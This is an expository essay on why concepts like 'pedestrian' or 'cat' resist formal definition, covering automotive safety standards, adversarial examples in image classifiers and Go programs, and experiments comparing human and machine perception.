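Philosophers looked for definitions of this kind long before engineers needed them. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks what virtue is, and Meno lists one virtue for a man, another for a woman, and others for children and the old. Socrates objects that he wants to know what all virtues have in common, just as someone who asks what a bee is wants to know what all bees have in common. The ideal answer is a set of conditions that every member of the category meets and nothing else does. Mathematics has many such definitions, and the definition of "prime number" is easy to turn into a program.

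Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that many ordinary words have no such definition. His example was "game". Board games, card games, ball games and the Olympic Games share no single feature that makes them all games. Their similarities overlap, like those of build, features and eye colour among members of a family, so he called them "family resemblances".

If "pedestrian" works like "game", nobody will find a single list of features that all pedestrians share. A formal definition can still consist of a long series of alternatives, such as a standing figure with certain parts, a seated figure in a wheelchair, or a figure with its head hidden. Wittgenstein dismissed as playing with words the reply that this whole series is what all the cases have in common, but a verification tool could easily use such a definition. The practical problem is completing the list,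 because there will always be pedestrians it doesn't cover, such as someone wearing a carnival costume or carrying a mattress.

Wittgenstein also said that people can draw a sharp boundary around a blurred concept for a special purpose. A road authority could rule that someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian and someone riding one isn't. This ruling would settle some borderline cases, but it would still use words like "bicycle", which have the same grounding problem.

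In 1975, the psychologists Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis tested family resemblance by asking people to list the attributes of items in categories such as furniture, fruit and vehicles. Few attributes applied to everything in a category. The items that people considered most typical shared the most attributes with the other members.

This work suggests a different form of definition. Choose a prototype, which is a typical or average cat, and count an image x as a cat if

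similarity(x, prototype) ≥ t

for some threshold t. The formula is short and precise, but it is useless without a good measure of similarity, and distance between pixel values is a very bad one. Suppose the pixel values in a photograph of a cat have a variance of σ², and somebody shifts the picture far enough that its new values are unrelated to the old ones at the same positions. The average squared difference between the two pictures is then 2σ². The average squared difference between the original and a plain rectangle of its average grey is only σ², so by this measure the grey rectangle is more like the cat than the same cat moved sideways. A better measure would compare ears and whiskers, but somebody would first have to define those.

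Rosch wrote in 1978 that to speak of a prototype is "a convenient grammatical fiction", because experiments measure people's judgements of how typical things are. Such judgements do not show that a category lacks a definition. Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found in 1983 that people rate some even numbers as better examples than others, although "even" has an exact definition that everyone in the experiment knew. The argument that "pedestrian" has no formal definition therefore depends less on psychology than on the grounding problem and the failure of every definition so far.

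### What can be specified for a car

Salay and Czarnecki contrast the requirement "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" with "detect obstacles within 10 metres". They think engineers could specify the obstacle requirement precisely and meet it with ordinary programming, using laser scanners, radar and signal processing. An obstacle is something solid in the way, and instruments can measure where solid things are. Engineers would still have to decide whether a plastic bag counts, but they could choose a minimum size without specifying what people mean by "bag".

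Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so a car that stops for all obstacles will stop for all pedestrians. The obstacle requirement is therefore enough for avoiding collisions, unless the car has to choose which of two objects to hit or needs to predict that a pedestrian may suddenly change direction. Salay and Czarnecki propose requiring engineers to check first whether they can fully specify a safety requirement, and to use machine learning only if they can't. Under this rule, the learned parts of a car would be exactly those with no complete specification.

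Salay and Czarnecki also asked how much of existing safety practice would still work without a specification. ISO 26262 is the main standard for hazards caused by faults in a car's electronics. It relies on engineers specifying each component completely, so that they can trace its behaviour back to the hazards it must prevent. Its software part lists 83 methods, including design rules, inspections and tests. Salay and Czarnecki judged which of the verification and testing methods would still be usable, counted a "highly recommended" method twice as heavily as a "recommended" one, and averaged the results over the standard's four risk levels.

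| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can understand how the model works | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people can't understand how the model works | 26% | 97% |

A neural network that recognises pedestrians usually has neither advantage. Salay and Czarnecki give no figure for that case, but lacking both advantages can't leave more methods usable than lacking one, so at most 26% of verification methods and 52% of testing methods would remain. These percentages measure how much of the standard's list still applies, not how much safety remains, because one remaining method might prevent more accidents than several of those lost.

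They propose replacing the complete specification with the strongest partial specification that engineers can write, along with requirements for the training and test data. The data should cover the whole range of inputs, with extra examples of the most dangerous situations. Even a crude partial specification can be useful. For instance, when a network is unsure about an object, the car could treat it as a pedestrian if it is under eight feet tall.

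Seshia and colleagues list other properties that people can write down for networks. A car detector should give the same output wherever the car is in the picture. A loan-approval network shouldn't reject someone who has a higher income than an approved applicant and is otherwise identical. But a detector that always outputs "no car" satisfies the first property, and a network that rejects every applicant satisfies the second.

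Later standards deal with learned components more directly, but they don't supply the missing definition. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) notes that neither ISO 26262 nor its companion standard ISO 21448, which covers hazards that occur without a malfunction, explicitly mentions deep neural networks. The most detailed guidance is in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in safety-related vehicle systems.

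According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), engineers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 derive their safety requirements from what the system must do, the range of inputs it will meet, desirable properties of AI systems, safety analyses, and weaknesses found in use. The draft that ISO circulated in 2024 has separate clauses on managing uncertainty in supervised learning and on refining the description of the inputs, but none of this provides a rule for deciding which images contain pedestrians.

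*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the change as a shift of attention from the program to the data and tools used to make it. It also criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into target error rates for the AI component. It argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves in some conditions while a person stays ready to take over. Even with a target error rate, engineers need human-labelled images to tell which answers are errors.

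### Labelled pictures in place of a definition

A tiny example shows how little a set of labels settles. Take pictures that are three squares wide and three high, with every square black or white, and suppose we want a program to recognise an upright bar. We label six pictures. The three with one black column and nothing else get "yes", and the three with one black row and nothing else get "no". Two possible rules are:

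- Rule A: answer "yes" if at least one column is completely black.
- Rule B: answer "yes" if the top row contains exactly one black square.

Both rules classify all six pictures correctly. If we also blacken the top-right corner of the picture with a black left column, most people would still see an upright bar, with a stray dot beside it. Rule A still outputs "yes", but rule B now outputs "no", so the new picture is an adversarial example for rule B, made by changing a single square.

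There are 2⁹ = 512 such pictures, and 506 of them have no label. Each of those could be a "yes" or a "no", so 2⁵⁰⁶ functions, roughly 10^152, match every label. Adding the picture with the stray dot to the training set would eliminate rule B but only halve the number of functions left. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 labelled training images out of about 10^7,398 possible ones.

A network's design and training procedure favour some of these functions over others, which is why networks usually do well on photographs they have never seen. But nothing ensures that they favour the function people have in mind. Work by Ilyas and colleagues on non-robust features suggests that networks often learn something closer to rule B, a pattern that fits the labels and that a small change can reverse.

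Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set cannot stand in for a specification. A specification covers every possible input, even if there are infinitely many, while a training set covers only its own examples and may not be representative. Dangerous situations are often rare, so the data may contain few of them, and the situations that cars encounter can change over time. Training also doesn't count as verification, because it only fits the model to the examples.

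A separate test set provides a guarantee, but only about the average error rate. If a network makes no errors on 10,000 randomly chosen test images, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on images from the same source is below about 0.03%. This is useful for setting a target error rate, but it doesn't rule out errors that an attacker could find.

### Exact rules and adversarial play

If adversarial examples exist because the specification is missing, networks should be much harder to fool when the right answer has an exact definition. The board game Go is a good test of this prediction. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, capture stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board than their opponent. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which many Go programs use, a computer can work out the winner of any finished game without human judgement.

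*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and its strength depends partly on how many search steps, called visits, it makes before each move. The researchers trained a second network solely to beat KataGo. This network could only make legal moves, and its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

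The first attack made KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the Tromp-Taylor rules. Human players would normally agree to remove the attacker's hopeless stones before counting, so the attack partly exploits a difference between the formal rules and custom. But KataGo had been trained and set up for the formal rules. Banning early passing stopped the attack completely.

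Wang and colleagues then found a more serious weakness, which doesn't depend on how players count the score. Their new attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, often until one move before the capture, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. At 4,096 visits per move, which should make KataGo much stronger than any human player, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million visits it still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the trick from its games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

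KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it began to win again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One of the two alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a network design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. Each row of the table shows how often an attacker trained against that program won. The first row comes from Wang and colleagues and the rest from Tseng and colleagues.

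| Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, May 2023 version | 4,096 | 47% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All five attackers used some version of the ring trick. Tseng and colleagues say people can easily handle all the positions involved. The defences did increase the compute needed for an attack, and defending against a fixed attacker takes fairly little compute, but none of the programs had learned to handle rings in general.

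Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) report a more encouraging result in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They mixed transformer layers with the usual convolutional ones, and the success rate of the ring attack fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, they measured this on 24 existing games supplied by Wang and colleagues. They did not train a new attacker against their network, and the other defences also looked good until somebody trained new attackers against them.

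A comment on *Beyond the Board: Exploring AI Robustness Through Go* offers a plausible explanation for the weakness. Go programs learn by playing against themselves. The winner of each game is always known, but large rings rarely come up, so the programs train on too few of them to learn how they work.

Go differs from image recognition in two ways that might matter. First, the rules of Go determine who has won a finished game, but working out the best move in the middle of one is far beyond any computer, because there are about 10^172 possible positions. Second, the ring attack is a long strategy, while an adversarial image is made by a small change to a single input.

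Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, studied a case much closer to adversarial images. The task is to decide whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true and false for its variables makes the whole formula true. For example,

(v₁ or v₂ or not v₃) and (v₁ or v₃)

is satisfiable, because it is true whenever v₁ is true. An attacker can delete "v₂" and "not v₃" from the first bracket, and the formula will still be satisfiable for the same reason. In general, as long as every bracket keeps at least one term that the known solution makes true, the right answer can't change. With images, researchers have to trust that a small change preserves the label, but here they can prove it.

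NeuroSAT, the network under attack, correctly answered about 89% of ordinary test problems. When the attackers changed 0.2% of the terms, it recognised fewer than half of the satisfiable formulas. Random changes of the same size made almost no difference, the same pattern Szegedy and colleagues found in images. Further training on altered formulas raised accuracy under a stronger attack only from 50% to 54%.

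Adversarial examples also occur in other tasks with exactly defined right answers, so an exact definition is not enough to prevent them. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes attacks that steer networks generating board-game moves towards illegal ones, although the rules define exactly which moves are legal. The concentric spheres task of Gilmer and colleagues is simpler still, because one line of arithmetic determines the class of every point.

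Robust recognition doesn't require a formal specification. People recognise cats and pedestrians without a written definition, and as far as anyone can tell, the tiny changes that fool networks rarely fool people.

### Errors without definitions and definitions without proofs

The missing specification may still make errors harder to fix. A Go program can play on from a strange position to the end of the game, where the rules determine who won, but a person has to label a strange image produced by an attack. Developers of image classifiers therefore have far fewer correct answers to train on, especially for images unlike any photograph. Unlimited correct answers haven't been enough to fix Go programs so far, although Wang and colleagues think that much more training against attackers might eventually mean that beating KataGo in this way takes too much computation to be practical.

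The lack of a formal specification mainly limits what can be proved about a network. "This program never loses from a winning position" is an exact claim about Go, and with unlimited computing power one could check it for any program. A single game can show that it is false of KataGo. Even unlimited computing power would not make it possible to check the claim "this network never misses a pedestrian", because nobody could tell the computer which images to check. Networks that advise pilots on avoiding other aircraft are easier to verify, since their inputs are a few measured quantities such as distance and speed, and engineers can write down what the advice should be.

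Better training could make a pedestrian detector more reliable without bringing anyone closer to a definition of a pedestrian. Even a perfect definition would not correct any of the detector's errors until somebody used it to test or retrain the network. Someone may even train a network that recognises every pedestrian correctly, but without a definition, its developers could prove only weaker claims about it, such as that its answer stays the same when the pixels in a particular photograph change slightly.

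## Human judgement as the standard of correctness

Without a formal definition of "cat", the only way to tell whether a network has misclassified a picture is to ask people. Nearly every error rate in research on adversarial examples rests on labels that people supplied. But people make mistakes and sometimes disagree, so it matters whether their answers define correctness or only approximate it.

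### Two definitions of an adversarial example

In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) takes the view that human judgement only approximates the standard of correctness. He coined the term "adversarial example" while working with Szegedy on the 2013 paper, and he defines it as an input an attacker has designed to make a model give a wrong answer, where "wrong" means wrong by an absolute standard of correct behaviour. Human labellers may be the best guide to that standard for pictures, but they also fall for optical illusions, and ideally a machine would be harder to fool than a person.

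On this definition, the change need not be small. Goodfellow's own example is a photograph he took of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". The photograph counts as an adversarial example because he looked for a setting that would fool the model. An input that was meant to fool the model but fails also counts, since otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100%.

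Other researchers define an adversarial example as an image that machines and people classify differently. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, treat this difference as part of what makes an image adversarial, but add that the definition is not settled.

The choice of definition affects whether people can have adversarial examples. Let f(x) be the model's answer to an image x, h(x) the answer people give and c(x) the correct answer. The model is wrong if f(x) ≠ c(x) under Goodfellow's definition, and if f(x) ≠ h(x) under the other. When people are tested instead of a model, h replaces f. Goodfellow's condition becomes h(x) ≠ c(x), which could be true or false. The other condition becomes h(x) ≠ h(x), which is never true, so that definition rules out adversarial examples for people.

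Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, illustrate this with prime numbers. People in a hurry are probably bad at guessing whether a number is prime, but arithmetic shows when they are wrong. Nobody can calculate c(x), the true class, for a picture. One can ask what stood in front of the camera when an ordinary photograph was taken, but an altered image is no longer a photograph of a real scene. As a working rule, Elsayed and colleagues therefore count an answer as wrong if it differs from the label people gave the unaltered image, as long as the change is too small to affect the true class. This rule still relies on human judgement, specifically an unhurried judgement of the original picture.

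### People in a hurry

This rule let Elsayed and colleagues test hurried people against unhurried ones. They showed 38 people pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of high-contrast noise, and asked them to press one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". They had built the perturbations to fool ten networks at once, each with an added layer that blurs pictures roughly as the eye does. In the main test, no pixel value changed by more than 32 out of 255. People can notice changes of that size, but with time to look they can still generally recognise the animal.

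In the sessions with cats and dogs, 29 of 35 people did worse on the altered pictures than on clean ones. As a control, the researchers also added each perturbation upside down, which degrades the picture about as much but hardly affects networks. 22 of the 35 did worse with the perturbation the right way up than upside down. In another test, neither of the two answers offered was correct, and the perturbations were slightly larger, at up to 40 out of 255. For example, people might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the targeted class more often than chance.

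The effect was modest. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appear to be the same data and estimates that the perturbations added 4 to 9 percentage points to the error rate, compared with the upside-down control. Another 50 people, who classified the cats and dogs without a time limit, got 13.5% of the adversarial pictures wrong and 8.9% of the controls. Some of the perturbations may therefore simply have covered up useful parts of the picture.

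Wichmann and Geirhos object to reading the 2018 experiment as proof that people have adversarial examples. The pictures appeared so briefly that people got only about 75% right even without any perturbation, when guessing would give 50%. The two choices were also always related classes. The experiment does show that when people are unsure, a perturbation built for networks can bias their choices in the same direction as the networks'.

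### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone asked people to predict how a machine had labelled images. Their eight experiments, with about 1,800 people, used images from five published sets, including abstract patterns that AlexNet had labelled "bagel" or "pinwheel". Depending on the experiment, 81% to 98% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, argue that this way of counting exaggerates the agreement. With 48 images and 48 possible labels, a person needed only two matches to count as agreeing with the machine. By their calculation, 45% of blindfolded participants would have passed. They worked out the average agreement instead:

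| Task | Chance | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between the machine's label and a random one | 50% | 74% |
| Choose between the machine's first and second choices | 50% | 62% |
| Choose among 48 labels | 2% | 10% |
| Match a label to one of eight images resembling television static | 12.5% | 29% |
| Guess which digit the machine saw in an altered one | 11% | 16% |
| Choose a label for a photograph with a small noisy patch | 50% | 73% |
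| Choose a label for a 3D object with an altered surface | 50% | 60% |

Agreement between people and the network also depended heavily on the alternative labels offered. The network classified one pattern, a bright orange curve, as a volcano with more than 99% confidence. People can easily pick "volcano" for this image when the alternatives are random, but Dujmović and colleagues instead offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can have a similar glowing curve. Across ten such images, agreement fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5% with similar-looking ones, close to the 25% expected from guessing. People had apparently been using colour and rough shape to rule out the random labels.

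Zhou and Firestone point out that people can say a cloud looks like a dog without thinking that it is one. A classifier that must pick a label from a fixed list cannot make this distinction, and neither could most of their participants. Zhou and Firestone also doubt that people could guess the machine's label when the perturbation changes every pixel slightly.

### Small changes and unlimited time

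Veerabadran and colleagues tested changes of this kind, from 2 to 16 steps out of 255, and let people look for as long as they liked. In one experiment, 389 people saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side. The researchers might have perturbed one towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", although the photograph showed neither. People chose the version that looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials and more like a truck in others.

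With perturbations of size 2/255, participants' choices matched the perturbation on 52% of trials, a small but statistically reliable difference from the 50% expected from guessing. A network that was not used to build the perturbations matched them on 85.3% of trials. If a person or network follows the perturbation on a share s of trials and guesses on the rest, the expected agreement is s + (1 − s)/2. The human result then corresponds to following the perturbation on 4% of trials, and the network's result to about 71%.

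People chose differently from the same pair of pictures when the question changed, so they were not just picking the more distorted one. But when they had to name what was in a single picture, they made relatively few mistakes, even with perturbations of 16/255. Small perturbations can therefore affect a close comparison between two pictures while barely changing how people classify each one.

### The crocodile conjecture

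Wichmann and Geirhos believe that tiny perturbations cannot make a person see an image as an arbitrarily chosen class. They call this the crocodile conjecture, after a photograph of bananas that an ordinary ResNet-50 labels as a crocodile after changes of at most 0.01 to each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. To refute the conjecture, someone would have to use a change of that size to make people choose "crocodile" over "banana" when the picture is shown at the centre of their gaze for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds.

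They admit that, strictly speaking, nobody knows whether the conjecture is true. They believe it because people rely heavily on shape, and a tiny perturbation cannot move an object's outline very far. Optical illusions and ambiguous drawings are not counterexamples, because each depends on a particular picture, whereas an attack on a network works on almost any photograph.

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reported much larger effects on people than the earlier experiments. The researchers generated perturbations using adversarially trained networks. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. With an L2 size of 30, perturbations from a robust network led people away from the original class about 90% of the time. When the perturbations targeted a particular class, people chose it 60% of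 the time, compared with 11% expected by chance. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect, and neither did random noise. Viewing times of up to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

Each of these images had 150,528 numbers, so an L2 size of 30 means a typical change of about 20 steps out of 255 per number. The crocodile conjecture allows an L2 size of at most 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.9. The perturbations were nearly eight times that limit, so they do not refute the conjecture. They do refute the broader assumption that if people's judgements are stable under random noise of a given size, they are stable under every change of that size. The method also worked when it started from pure noise, much like the search that Salvatore and colleagues used to sample perceptual manifolds, although the results were often unconvincing for some classes.

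Whether the people in this experiment made mistakes is less clear. Gaziv and colleagues describe such effects as "bugs" in human vision. But if most people see a bird in an altered picture of a dog, one could equally say that the picture now shows a bird and the old label no longer applies. (A study of strongly perturbed CIFAR-10 images raises the same doubt about some of their labels.) Both readings fit the data, and asking more people would not decide between them. Elsayed and colleagues anticipated this difficulty, writing that anyone hoping to fool people with unlimited time will need a better source of correct answers than human labels.

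### Unequal tests

Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, argue that researchers often compare people and machines using unequal tests. A machine's answer can be read directly, but people's descriptions leave out much of what they perceive. Their example is a set of audio clips that a speech-recognition program interprets as commands. Earlier researchers had called the clips unintelligible to people because nobody could transcribe them.

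Lepori and Firestone made similar clips and set easier tasks in five experiments, recruiting 100 people for each. Listeners who struggled to transcribe the words could still tell a clip from the same clip played backwards, supply the last word of a familiar saying and answer simple sums. The earlier test had exaggerated the difference between people and the program.

Display equipment can also make people and networks seem less similar than they are. A network receives exact numbers, while a person looks at a screen, and some published perturbations are too small to change any displayed pixel. Nobody could see such a change, even if their idea of a cat were very similar to the network's. But tests can exaggerate the similarity too, as the random alternatives in the volcano example did.

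People's answers to an image depend on how long they look, what they are asked and what options they have, so h(x) is harder to use as a standard. Engineers have to fix those conditions before they measure a network against human judgement, and the same network can be right or wrong depending on the conditions they choose.

### Images that people cannot tell apart

Even under fixed conditions, human perception may not give a consistent boundary between two classes. In *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* (2025), Kamberov calls two inputs Doppelgängers if a person cannot tell them apart at the time. A classifier that labels them differently has an adversarial Doppelgänger. In one example, a network labelled one picture "Persian" and another "tabby", though most people cannot tell the two pictures apart.

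Kamberov thinks that L∞ and L2 distance are poor measures of what people can distinguish, so he builds a distance from the Doppelgängers themselves. Let n be the number of links in the shortest chain from x to y in which each image is indistinguishable from the next. The perceptual distance is

n / (1 + n),

or 1 if no chain connects them. Doppelgängers are therefore ½ apart, and two images that need one intermediate image are ⅔ apart.

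If A looks the same as B, and B looks the same as C, A may still look different from C. Suppose people can tell two lights apart only if one is at least 2% brighter. A chain of 37 steps, each just under 2%, can then lead from one light to another that is twice as bright. People can see the difference between the first light and the last, even though they can't see any single step. If a classifier labels the first light "dim" and the last "bright", its label must change somewhere along the chain, between two neighbouring lights that look identical.

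Kamberov's main result generalises this. Inputs connected by some chain belong to the same group, and a classifier can use m labels without adversarial Doppelgängers only if there are at least m separate groups. If there are fewer, he calls the classification problem "not well defined", and no amount of robust training can eliminate the Doppelgängers. For instance, photographs taken every minute as a tadpole turns into a frog would probably form a single group, so no classifier could separate "tadpole" from "frog" without splitting a pair that looks the same.

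Nobody can see a change of one step out of 255 in a single pixel value, and a chain of at most about 38 million such changes connects any two standard ImageNet inputs. Every image classifier that gives at least two different answers across all possible pixel lists therefore has adversarial Doppelgängers. This is less worrying than it sounds because, as with Turnbull and Čevora's argument about boundaries, they need not lie near clear photographs.

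A "don't know" label would not remove them either, since the classifier would label one image "cat" and the other "don't know" in some indistinguishable pairs. Kamberov gives a similar warning about using a special label for unfamiliar data. But in practice, switching from "cat" to "don't know" will usually do less harm than switching from "cat" to "dog".

He also proves that, for well-defined problems, robustness to Doppelgängers need not reduce accuracy. Suppose the Doppelgängers of each image make up at least 1% of its class, and a classifier gets more than 99% of every class right. Any image it gets wrong must have a Doppelgänger that it gets right, because otherwise the error rate for that class would be at least 1%. Every error is therefore part of an adversarial pair, and the only way to become more robust is to become more accurate. However, the pictures that look identical to one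 photograph of a cat surely make up far less than 1% of all cat pictures, so a real classifier would have to be almost perfect for this to apply.

### Disagreement over ordinary photographs

People also disagree about unaltered pictures. In 2019, Joshua Peterson and colleagues published 511,400 human answers for the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, about 51 per image. On average, people gave the official label about 95% of the time. The best ordinary classifier scores 99.5%, so the official labels are a stricter standard than a typical person's quick judgement.

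Some official labels are wrong as well. In 2021, Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller used a program to flag suspicious labels in several datasets and asked people to check them. They found errors in 54 of CIFAR-10's test labels (0.54%) and 2,916 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation labels (5.8%). The labels the program did not flag may contain more errors.

ImageNet is harder to label because it has 1,000 classes, many of them obscure, such as the dhole, an Asian wild dog that most people could not name. It also gives each picture only one label, although Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues estimated in 2020 that about a fifth of the pictures contain objects from more than one class. A network can therefore be marked wrong for correctly identifying an object in the picture.

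These problems limit how much one can learn from the last percentage point of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the best classifier's predictions now differ from the labels about as often as the labels are known to be wrong. But these problems cannot explain adversarial examples, because the top robust model on the RobustBench leaderboard fails on 26% of test images when attacked with perturbations of up to 8/255, nearly 50 times the known rate of label errors.

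### Requirements based on what people tolerate

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) turned human judgement into requirements that a computer can check. Their principle is that if a change to a picture doesn't affect people's answers, it shouldn't affect a network's either. They chose eight changes that could cause accidents, including frost, blur and altered brightness, and measured each on a scale from 0 to 1 with standard image-quality formulas. About 2,000 people then saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and said whether it contained a car.

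For each kind of change, the researchers estimated the level at which people's accuracy begins to fall, which was 0.84 for frost on ImageNet pictures. The network must then be at least as accurate on pictures with frost up to that level as on the originals. A second requirement concerns only whether the network keeps giving the same answers, so engineers can check it on unlabelled pictures.

None of the 13 tested networks met the requirements with 95% confidence, although some came very close. With random noise, for example, ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 99.53% to 99.08%. In one of the worst failures, a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed.

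The test is also stricter for networks than for people. The tolerated range extends until a statistical test detects a drop in human accuracy, so a slight drop can go unnoticed. A network passes only if there is 95% confidence that its accuracy doesn't drop at all. A network with no measured drop would normally still fail because of sampling error, and people might fail this test too.

The requirements are partial, and they cover randomly chosen amounts of frost or blur, not the worst change an attacker could find. The limits also have to be measured again for each new kind of picture. For CIFAR-10 pictures, the frost limit was 0.61. Several of the same researchers continued the work in 2024 with 14 kinds of change and more than 7,000 people, and concluded that the gap between networks and people was larger than earlier tests had suggested.

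### Bird or bicycle?

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), by Tom Brown, Nicholas Carlini, Ian Goodfellow and others, proposed a contest in which a classifier only had to tell birds from bicycles. Attackers could submit any image, which did not have to lie within a norm ball around an original photograph. An image counted only if every member of a panel of human labellers agreed that it clearly showed a bird, or that it clearly showed a bicycle. The classifier could decline to answer on some images, but one confident mistake on an image that counted would defeat it.

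These rules avoid many of the difficulties with human judgement. Nobody has to define "bird", because the labellers only have to recognise one, and the rules exclude ambiguous pictures. However, a panel has to look at every successful attack, which is slow, and a model that survived the contest could still fail on images that nobody submitted. A contest can also leave out ambiguous pictures more easily than a self-driving car can ignore a half-hidden figure in fog.

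The organisers began with a warm-up round of preset attacks and planned to open the prize contest once somebody had clearly solved the warm-up. The best entry on the public leaderboard, from January 2019, still misclassified about 5% of images under the hardest of those attacks. The prize contest apparently never opened, and most researchers kept using norm balls, which need no panel of labellers.

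## Small-perturbation robustness as a substitute specification

Since nobody could define "sloth" in terms of pixels, researchers adopted a rule they could write down: if a photograph x has the label y, every image within a distance ε of x also has the label y. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe this as label propagation, in which a person labels one photograph and the rule extends that label to nearby images.

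### Local and global robustness

A classifier f is locally robust at x if

for all x′, if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then f(x′) = f(x),

where ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two images. This has the same "if P, then Q" shape as the specification for sorting. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, also fit it into the usual scheme for verification, with the network as the system, the attacker as its environment and robustness as the property to prove. Somebody still has to choose the distance. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that such metrics are "choices of the analyst and not intrinsic properties of the world".

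The formula requires only that the label stay the same, so a network that labels a sloth "race car" throughout the ball satisfies it. Robust accuracy uses the stricter condition f(x′) = y, where a person supplies y. Even this condition applies only inside the balls, and the balls of radius 8/255 around all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images together contain at most about one in 10^3,613 of the possible images.

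Applying the rule everywhere would give global robustness:

for all x and x′, if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then f(x′) = f(x).

No classifier that uses two labels on a connected space can satisfy this rule, however small ε is. The label has to switch somewhere, as with the photograph that fades from a sloth into a race car, and the images just before and after the switch break the rule.

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove this result and conclude that certifying robustness is futile, because a classifier that is robust at the chosen points must fail at others. Their example is a classifier for single numbers, trained with 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in one class and 0.7 and 1 in the other. The trained classifier switches classes at about 0.695, so it is robust at 0.7 only to changes of about 0.005, and it is not robust at all at the switching point.

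Their conclusion is too strong. If the classifier had switched labels at 0.55, every training point would have been robust to changes of almost 0.15, although the classifier would still have failed at 0.55 itself. A robustness proof for one photograph also holds regardless of what happens at a distant boundary. Checking robustness point by point has a more serious limitation, which is that engineers need assurance about photographs nobody has taken yet. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) makes this objection.

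Several papers have tried to repair the global definition of robustness, but *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) found no agreed version. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) adds a "cannot certify" label and allows two neighbouring images to get different labels if one of them gets that label. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) requires robustness only where the network's confidence exceeds a threshold, and looks for the lowest threshold at which the network meets that requirement. The network that mistook a sloth for a race car would need a threshold above 99%.

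Models that output a number can satisfy a global rule more easily, because a number can change gradually. *SECURE* (2026), a paper on predicting road collisions, requires that, for every input, no perturbation up to ε change the output by more than a fixed amount.

### Changes outside the ball

Few people would notice if a photograph were shifted sideways by one pixel. But at a sharp edge between black and white, the shift changes some pixel values from 0 to 1, the largest possible L∞ distance. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) altered a photograph of a rose hip with noise, motion blur and stronger colours. Each change had an L∞ size of 240/255, but the picture still showed a rose hip. Rotations, stickers and changes of lighting also usually fall far outside a small L∞ ball.

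Robustness inside the perturbation ball need not extend to changes outside it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues tested an MNIST network by Madry and colleagues that had withstood every known attack up to an L∞ size of 0.3. When they altered only the background more than two pixels from the strokes, the network misclassified every digit. They also drew lines across the digits at random angles, and needed a median of six tries to find an error.

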